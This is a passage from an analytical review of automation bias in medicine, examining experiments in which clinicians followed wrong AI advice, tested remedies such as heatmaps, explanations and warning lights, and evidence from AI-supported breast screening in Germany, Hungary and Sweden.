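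Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

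As in the mammography experiment, the trial compared bad advice with good advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate the harm done by bad recommendations from the benefit of good ones. It also does not show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. It does show that the training and the freedom to ignore the software were not enough to prevent its errors from affecting physicians' judgement.

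Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points.

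Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84 percent of the right ones (568 of 680), so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations could be as high as 54 percent. Participants decided correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted every recommendation.

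Reviewers like these would be much less useful with better software. By the break-even rule from the previous section, reviewers who reject half of the wrong recommendations and 16 percent of the right ones improve on the software only if it is wrong in more than about one case in four. Even this calculation overstates their benefit, because a nurse who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

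On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. Frequent feedback had little effect on trust, which declined modestly over the 21 cases in one of the two sets and not at all in the other, although more than half of the advice was bad. Most participants were nurses, and the researchers did not set out to test whether they could have made these diagnoses themselves. Like Goddard's general practitioners, many may not have known the right answer.

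In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real case records each. For two of the four, the clinicians had a tool that underlines behaviours relevant to autism and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0 percent of the time, and those who had completed their training were right 67 percent of the time.

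The percentages appear to rest on ten decisions, because they fit the study's other figures only if the trainees were right in none of four and the trained clinicians in four of six. One different answer would have moved either result by at least 17 points. The trained clinicians did no better when the tool was right (56 percent), which suggests that many of them paid little attention to it. Overall, accuracy was 57 percent with the tool and 67 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong.

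### Labels that the outcomes contradict

Doctors sometimes find out what happened to their patients, which could lead them to stop trusting a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict how patients would respond to the drug. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label.

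The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with the high label and 56 percent of those with the low label. Afterwards, they rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70 and 20. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the high label and 51 for the low label.

The doctors' own prescribing helped to make the label look right. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 high-label patients and 17 of the 30 low-label patients, so about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. A doctor who counted recoveries would see about five more in the high-label group, which would seem to confirm the software's prediction. To find the mistake, she would have to compare only the patients she had treated, and even then she would have only about three untreated high-label patients to compare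 them with.

In the second experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the patients with the high label and 37 percent of those with the low label, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

This is harder to excuse, because the low-label patients offered a reasonable comparison. A typical physician left about 19 of them untreated and would have seen about 13 of those recover, compared with about eight of the 11 she treated. The label explains the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but not why physicians thought a useless drug worked moderately well even for patients who supposedly responded poorly to it. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when recovery is common.

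Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. They had no knowledge of the disease, no other information about the patients and no hint that the classification was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Only the first experiment measured how reliable physicians thought the AI was, and this made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug. The experiments had no group that saw the patients without labels. They do show that feedback on outcomes can fail as a safeguard even when it is immediate and complete, partly because doctors' decisions determine what feedback they get.

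### Advice that clinicians ignore

Other doctors make the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to good advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study relied little on AI, which is a mistake only if the software is right more often than they are when the two disagree.

In one trial, physicians probably scored lower because they ignored the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some of them with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

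The same group of people can both accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Choudhury's participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected one in six of the right ones. Hedman's participants gave up more than half of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and they still misdiagnosed at least 17 percent of the photographs for which the right diagnosis had the highest probability on the screen. Both groups could not tell well enough when the advice was wrong, so it would be misleading to call either too trusting or too sceptical. Making them more suspicious in general would have led them to reject more of the good advice as well.

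Doctors defer to human advice too. In *Do as AI say*, an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, some physicians believed that advice came from an AI system and others believed that it came from a human expert. Wrong advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A junior doctor who follows a consultant's mistaken opinion may be doing much the same thing as one who follows mistaken software, but a hospital can give the same software to every doctor it employs.

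### From the experiment to the clinic

All of these experiments contain far more errors than a screening radiologist would meet in her daily work.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Origin of the errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Invented | Other mammograms, with right advice |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 | Invented | The same photographs, without advice |
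| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | A real product, on selected cases | The same mammograms, without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Planted in a real model's answers | Other physicians, with unaltered advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | Planted | Right recommendations |
| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8 | A real tool, on selected cases | Right suggestions, and cases without the tool |
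| Vinas and colleagues | Labels unrelated to outcomes | Invented | Patients with the other label |

Since errors this frequent invite suspicion, the experiments may understate deference in practice, where perhaps only one output in a thousand is wrong.

Other features could push the results the other way. No patient comes to harm if a participant clicks through carelessly, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based experiment with eight cases has a limited ability to capture the risk in a real decision. A doctor responsible for a real patient may check more carefully, but she may also find it safer to agree with the software, because she could then point to its output if the decision turned out badly. It is difficult to know which motive would be stronger without observing her at work.

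The results also depend on which errors the experiment includes. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of cases, and if these are also hard for people, the clinician may have been wrong even without the software. An experimenter can plant errors on easy cases, which clinicians are more likely to get right alone, but those errors are also easier to spot. Taib's readers found 71 percent of the cancers the software missed when they worked alone. But the researchers had selected the mammograms, and the cancers that the product misses in routine use may be harder to see.

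Cancer was also extremely common in Taib's test, present in 40 of the 60 mammograms. Because of the prevalence effect, readers' sensitivity in real screening could be lower both with and without the software, so the 32-point fall might be larger or smaller there.

The sequence in Dratsch's experiment, ten correct suggestions followed by a run of errors, would be odd for a stable product but resembles what could happen after an update. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the AI system or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test the software on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

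Readers can also find more cancers overall with AI even if they become much less sensitive to the cancers that the software misses. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and the software flags 8 of them. If Taib's figures applied to the other two, a reader would find an average of 1.4 of them without AI and 0.8 with it, a loss of about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women. She would make up for this if the marks raised her sensitivity on the eight flagged cancers by eight percentage points. But the women helped by the software would be different from the women harmed by it, and nobody could tell from the total number of cancers found that some women had been harmed.

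## Experiments on reducing deference

Making clinicians suspicious of everything the software produces is the easiest way to reduce deference, but they would also reject more of its good advice. A useful remedy has to make them more suspicious of wrong advice in particular. To test for that, researchers need to present the same wrong advice with and without the remedy and also measure how clinicians respond to correct advice, but few experiments do both.

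### Answering before the software does

One old idea is to have the clinician commit to an answer before she sees the software's. She then has to examine the case herself, and she can see whether the software's answer differs from hers. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes the user think before accepting a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of AI-assisted decisions in general, found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did, and that they worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A hospital that lets its doctors pick the version they prefer may therefore end up with one that protects patients less well.

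Trials with clinicians are less encouraging. Everett and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026), compared diagnostic workflows in which either a language model or the clinician gave an opinion first. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the two workflows reached 85 and 82 percent accuracy, against 75 percent with conventional resources and 90 percent for the model alone. Both orders helped, with little difference between them. But overall accuracy is a blunt measure of deference when the model errs in only one case in ten. Even if one order had halved the rate at which clinicians accepted the model's errors, from 50 to 25 percent, their accuracy would have risen by at most 2.5 points.

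AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more direct comparison, an experiment with planted errors led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, and the researchers had shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category. Giving their own reading first seems to have hardly protected the radiologists from these errors. They followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent) when they gave their own reading first.

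The same weakness appears in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands and gave their own answers before seeing an AI system's heatmap and then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The system had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, except when it was wrong and, among the students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality.

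In the nephrology trial, clinicians rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one after seeing the model's suggestions, but they had few opportunities to do so. Unassisted clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 percent of cases, and the model did so in 77.1 percent. If their errors were unrelated, a clinician would have had a right answer and a wrong suggestion in only about 9 percent of cases. Clinicians with the model reached 57.5 percent, so they did not use many of its correct suggestions.

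One drawback of answering first is that a clinician may then defend her answer when she should give it up. Jackson and colleagues found only one medical study that compared answering first with seeing the recommendation first, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the recommendation first. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that considering the software's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing the case over in sequence. This result is only loosely relevant here, because the hand-off can go from person to software or from software to person.

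People who answer first still take some of the AI's advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents changed 9.7 percent of their 2,230 readings after seeing the AI output. Their sensitivity for breasts that experts had graded as suspicious rose from 72.0 to 82.3 percent.

The other drawback is that a proper unaided reading takes as long as an ordinary one, so the software saves the clinician no time, even though hospitals often buy it to save time. A clinician in a hurry can also enter a placeholder and wait for the software's answer. But if she does the reading properly, the hospital gets a record of what she thought before the software influenced her, which no other remedy provides.

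### When an explanation can be checked

An explanation gives a doctor something to check besides the answer. Suppose she has one minute for a case that would take her two minutes to work out alone. The software recommends a lower dose of a drug on the grounds that yesterday's blood test showed failing kidneys. She can look up the result in ten seconds, and if it is normal, she has caught an error she might otherwise have missed.

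Software might call a shadow on an X-ray pneumonia because of its density and position. To check that explanation, a clinician has to decide whether a shadow with that density and position is pneumonia, which is the question she started with. The explanation saves her no time if she does this. If she accepts the explanation because it sounds competent, it has only made the software's answer more persuasive.

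An explanation helps only if checking it is easier than solving the case, and if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. If wrong answers come with reasons as convincing as those for right ones, clinicians will accept more of both and catch fewer errors than they would without the reasons. Explanations are also poorly suited to omission errors, because software that has missed a tumour has no finding to explain.

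Studies of explanations have produced conflicting results. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the software was wrong. One of the six studies that found no effect, a randomised survey that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, used written cases of hospital patients to test whether explanations would protect clinicians from biased models. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and explaining the advice did not solve the problem.

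### Heatmaps on mammograms

Pesapane's study found a much larger benefit. The radiologists read the mammograms unaided, then with plain AI recommendations, and then with heatmaps that coloured the areas the model had relied on. With the heatmaps, they followed wrong recommendations about half as often. The rate fell from 36.1 to 17.8 percent when the recommendation came first, and from 33.9 to 17.2 percent when it came second. Among the least experienced readers, it fell from 41.7 to 20.0 percent when the recommendation came first.

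Even with heatmaps, wrong recommendations misled the radiologists in 63 of 360 readings (17.5 percent). The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The odds of following a wrong recommendation that came first fell by about 62 percent based on the raw counts, but by 44 percent in the researchers' statistical model. The figures for junior readers come from two radiologists, who went from being misled in 25 of 60 readings to 12 of 60.

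A bigger problem is that every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice. The rounds were at least a month apart, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from growing wary of software that was wrong 30 percent of the time. The study would have been more convincing if half of the radiologists had seen the heatmaps before the plain recommendations.

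The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers changed the recommended category, and if they kept the model's original heatmap, the two would sometimes have mismatched. A reader could have noticed, for example, a recommendation of high suspicion next to a map with little on it. When a model makes its own error, the heatmap reflects whatever caused the error and may look consistent with the wrong answer.

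On mammograms whose AI recommendations the researchers had not altered, readers were 86.2 percent accurate unaided and 90.1 percent accurate with AI and heatmaps, so they evidently still benefited from good advice. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, it does not show whether the heatmaps led readers to reject some good advice they would have accepted from AI without heatmaps.

### Explanations from language models

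A language model can write out its reasons, which might be easier to check than a patch of colour. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnoses, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: the answer alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

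| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text around the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce.

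In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. This gives little support to the paper's conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from the model being right slightly more often, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 when it gave a bare answer. On the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

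A statistical analysis that accounted for whether the advice was correct still favoured showing the reasoning, so the benefit may be real. It could come from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily when they can see the argument for it. That would be good for patients, but it would increase deference rather than reduce it.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors learn to draw up such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. This may be partly because a list takes more work to check. A radiologist who takes it seriously has to assess five short arguments instead of one, and the model has already ranked them for her. There is also more to read, since the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189, compared with 63 for the bare answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model was wrong on more cases in the list format and some of its mistakes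 may have been more tempting.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A hospital could have other software point out doubtful recommendations instead of asking the doctor to find them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint reporting trial NCT07328815. They recruited 72 physicians already trained in AI and gave them six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

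Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two "nudges", cues meant to steer people's attention without restricting their choices. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown at the top of the panel to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's colour depended on the average of three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green if it was 100 percent. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

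Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the quality of the reasoning, including the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be large or barely worthwhile. If all of the benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

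This trial comes closer than the others to a proper test of a remedy, because it randomly assigned physicians to receive the remedy or not and gave both groups the same wrong advice. But the published result is a single score across good and bad recommendations, so it does not show how often physicians caught bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. It also does not show which of the two nudges worked. I can only guess, but the light, unlike a general accuracy figure, gives information about the individual case.

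The errors may again have been easier to detect than natural ones. The researchers wrote them into the recommendations, so other models, and even GPT-5.1 itself, had a fair chance of catching them. When a model makes its own mistake, models built in similar ways may well make the same one and turn the light green.

A red light would also be less likely to mark an error in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. In the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, about 89 percent of red lights would have marked an error. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, it will make 50 errors and produce 135 red lights. Only 40 of those lights, or 30 percent, will mark an error, and the other ten errors will get no red light. With so many false alarms, doctors may learn to discount the red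 lights, as readers can with false marks on mammograms.

### Stated confidence and known error rates

Software can also report its confidence in each output. This is most useful if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten outputs given 90 percent confidence are right. Jackson and colleagues found two studies of stated certainty. In one, stating certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the stated certainty was high. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the software's certainty was low.

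High confidence can be dangerous even when software is well calibrated. If perfectly calibrated software gives 99 percent confidence to 800 cases, eight will be wrong, and clinicians will have the least reason to check them. A trial registered at the University of California, San Francisco, is designed to test whether showing a range of uncertainty around each prediction helps clinicians recover from deliberately misleading predictions. It uses eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness.

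A doctor who knows that the software is wrong 5 percent of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing clinicians performance figures increased their trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared performance figures with two kinds of explanation among 121 participants. Average sensitivity was 60 to 62 percent in all three groups, compared with 10 percent when participants used a conventional scoring rule. The advice itself evidently accounted for most of the improvement, and explaining it added little beyond stating how well the model performed.

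Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with the software more often when it gave instructions than when it neutrally described its findings. A hospital could ask for descriptions instead of instructions, which would add almost no time, though clinicians might then follow good advice less often too.

### Training, experience and time

Training is the remedy institutions choose most readily, but the evidence for it is poor. In the earlier ChatGPT trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still scored 14 points lower when the recommendations were flawed. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of them consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among those who did was closer to 20 points. In the traffic-light trial, the nudges improved scores even though the physicians had already had at least ten hours of training,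 so training had not made other help unnecessary.

Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made those decisions worse. General lessons about how AI works may be the wrong thing to teach. Pesapane's team recommends, but did not test, training on the software's common failures and on cases where the software and the reader disagreed. Radiologists would then at least know where to look.

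Clinical experience seems to reduce deference to wrong advice, but not enough. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. In Pesapane's study, when the recommendation came first, the most experienced readers followed plain recommendations that were wrong in 30.0 percent of readings, compared with 41.7 percent for the least experienced. A hospital can choose to have experienced clinicians review the software's output, but this would take up the time of its scarcest staff, who may also gain less from good advice. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

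More time is an obvious remedy, but the experiments have mostly tested time pressure, such as a ten-second countdown for pathologists. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians without AI less accurate, while those with AI relied on it enough to make up the loss. Deferring under pressure can therefore be sensible if the software is good. Extra time lets a doctor examine a case properly, but she may spend it on the next case or on looking longer at the software's answer.

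### Hiding the output

A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, included in Jackson and colleagues' review, proposes hiding some AI output from clinicians to reduce automation bias. Choosing what to hide is difficult. In the eardrum experiment, correct advice helped about as much as wrong advice harmed. With effects like these, hiding the advice helps only in cases where the software is wrong more than half the time, and a hospital that could identify those cases would do better to fix the software.

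Hiding the output on routine cases serves a different purpose, which is to keep clinicians in practice. They get most of these cases right alone, so they lose little by working without advice. But if the software decides which cases are routine, clinicians soon learn that a blank space on the screen means much the same as a "normal" tag.

A hospital could avoid this by hiding the software's output on a random share of all cases. It would also learn how its clinicians perform without the software, which it needs to know to tell whether they are deferring. Patients in the hidden share would lose the benefit of good advice, unless the software checked the decision afterwards, as a safety-net alert does.

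### Ranking the remedies

Ranked by how well the evidence shows that they reduce the harm from wrong advice, the remedies come out roughly as follows.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light on doubtful advice | One randomised trial with a clear but imprecise benefit | Simulation only |
| Explanations | Many experiments with conflicting results; the largest benefit comes from six radiologists | Simulation only |
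| Answering first | Less over-reliance in a general study, little protection for radiologists | Simulation, and live screening |
| Stated confidence | Two studies, with worse decisions when the software was highly certain | Simulation only |
| More time | Studies of time limits, not of extra time | Simulation only |
| Training | Trained physicians still misled; no untrained group for comparison | Simulation only |
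| Hiding output on routine cases | A proposal, with no direct test of its effect on routine work | Not yet tested in this form |

The warning light ranks first because of how its trial was designed, and a single failed replication could lower its rank. Explanations have been studied far more, but a hospital that buys an "explainable" product cannot tell from those studies whether its doctors will catch more errors or fewer. It would have to test that product's explanations with its own staff, using errors the software actually makes.

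Having the reader answer before seeing the software's output ranks below both on this measure, but it may be the most sensible choice for a hospital that has to decide now. Some breast screening programmes already use a version of it in their safety-net alerts. If the reader does it honestly, she has to examine the case herself, and the hospital could use the record of her first answers to see how often the software changes her mind and whether those changes were right.

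## Breast screening programmes that use AI

Screening programmes have the real patients, rare cancers and real consequences that the experiments lack. But nobody plants errors in a screening programme, so a cancer that the software and both readers miss does not appear in the results until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. De Vries and colleagues name Hungary, the Danish capital region and some clinics in the United States as places that already use AI in breast screening. The fullest account of what readers do with the software's output comes from Germany.

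### The German results

Eisemann and colleagues ran the PRAIM study at the 12 German sites with Vara MG. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women, of whom 461,818 had complete enough records for the analysis. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from that viewer, and as a control if neither did.

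With AI support, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6 percent more than the 5.7 they found without it (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it.

The researchers adjusted these figures with a statistical model. Before adjustment, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with it and 38.4 without. The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Some adjustment was unavoidable because radiologists often chose their viewer after seeing the software's tag, which left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group. The model gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. As a check, the researchers used the model to estimate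 the effect of a sham intervention and got a result close to zero, as expected. But the margin of error was about ten percent either way, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so treating them does not help her.

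### What readers did with the alerts

A reader who sees a safety-net alert has already formed her own judgement and can compare the alert with it. In the AI-supported group, 3,959 examinations scored above the alert threshold. Readers saw an alert for 2,233 of them, presumably because they had already called the rest suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts (48 percent) and rejected 1,156. The consensus conferences recalled 541 of the women whose alerts the readers had accepted, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of them.

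Radiologists who reject half of the alerts are not approving them automatically, but some of the alerts they rejected may have been correct. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, the radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers, though the number would be far lower if they chose well. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for any cancers missed this way after two to three years of follow-up.

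The alerts accounted for at most 204 extra detected cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, and that maximum would be most of the modelled gain. The researchers write that the programme would have missed all 204 without the alerts, but this is probably an overestimate. Every woman had another reader, who interpreted the images independently and could have sent her to the conference without an alert.

A Hungarian programme used its software in a similar way, but radiologists there rejected nearly all of the flags. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe four sites where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they cleared a woman whose mammogram the software had flagged as suspicious, another experienced radiologist reviewed her images. In the first seven months of routine use, these additional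 radiologists reviewed 1,186 flagged cases, recalled 48 women and found 11 cancers. The second look in Aberdeen had similar results and also found 11 cancers.

The German software's alerts were much more selective than the Hungarian software's, so the different rejection rates don't mean that Hungarian radiologists are more independent than German ones. The German software scored only 1.5 percent of all examinations above its alert threshold, while the Hungarian software flagged 7.4 percent of examinations after the readers had cleared them. The Hungarian programme had already raised its threshold after the pilot to fit its staffing. According to a simulation by Ng and colleagues, an even stricter threshold would have reduced the flags from 1,186 to 457 and still caught ten of the 11 cancers.

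### What readers did with the normal tag

A reader can see the normal tag before she has looked at the breast images. Readers sent 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI-supported group to a consensus conference, or about one in 19, so they were not approving every tagged examination without looking at the images. A second reader who was not using the AI viewer may have sent some of them.

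The objections rarely led to a cancer diagnosis. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, and doctors confirmed 20 cancers, about one for every 95 women recalled. Among the women with accepted alerts, they found more than one for every three.

Because the software also scored the control examinations, the two groups can be compared.

| Examinations that the software rated normal | With AI support | Without AI support |
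|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsied | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

In the raw figures, readers with AI support recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women than the control group did. This gives little support to the suggestion by Eisemann and colleagues that the tag "may exploit automation bias" and so spare healthy women a recall. However, readers with AI support also recalled more of the women without a tag (9.2 percent, compared with 7.0 percent in the control group), so the recall rate for tagged women could have been even higher without the tag.

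The number of cancers found is more worrying. Readers with AI support found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Perhaps the tag made them less careful and they missed the other 16.

But this calculation is unadjusted and based on small numbers, and chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 15 to 20. The radiologists' choice of viewer also distorts the result. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination had a reason to finish the case in her ordinary viewer, which had better tools for suspicious images. If her colleague also used the ordinary viewer, the cancer counted for the control group. The control readers may also have known about the tags, since the worklist displayed them before the radiologists chose a viewer.

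The other rows of the table also point towards selection. If the tag had made readers careless, we would expect them to have sent a smaller share of these women to conference, but the share was about the same. The gap appears only later, at biopsy, when doctors have more images and less reason to care about the tag. It looks as if the control group contained more women with something to find. This is only a guess, because careless readers could also have sent the wrong women to conference.

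### Sixteen seconds

Readers in the AI-supported group spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Each examination has four images, so 16 seconds is four seconds per image. The mean for tagged examinations was 39 seconds, so readers either spent much longer on some of them or left them open while doing something else.

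The reading times do not establish that the tag made radiologists hurry. The software tags the images with the least to see in them, which radiologists would probably read faster anyway. For technical reasons, the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in one batch, which is a better reason for concern. In an ordinary session, about one woman in 160 has a cancer that the programme will find, compared with about one in 5,800 in a batch of tagged examinations. The prevalence effect described earlier should be strongest in such a batch, because the reader has no suspicious cases to keep her alert and the software has labelled every image normal.

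The radiologists who then switched viewers for the remaining examinations did not see the alerts, which appear only in the AI viewer. They therefore used the AI to speed up reading but not to catch missed cancers. In the control group, 3,140 examinations scored above the alert threshold, but no reader saw a warning.

The radiologists switched viewers for practical reasons. For part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together, which radiologists find useful when something looks suspicious. Marks made in one viewer also did not display properly in another, which caused problems at the consensus conference when colleagues used different software. These limitations therefore affected which women had the protection of an alert.

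### Sweden: one reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, so no statistical model has to correct for the radiologists' choices. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each examination, depending on its risk score, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

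Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44 percent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was only slightly higher with AI (2.2 percent, compared with 2.0 percent in the control group) and the share of false positives was the same in both groups.

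Finding more cancers does not help women if the extra ones would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure, because a woman whose cancer appears between screening rounds did not benefit from her last screening. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and narrowly did so. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48).

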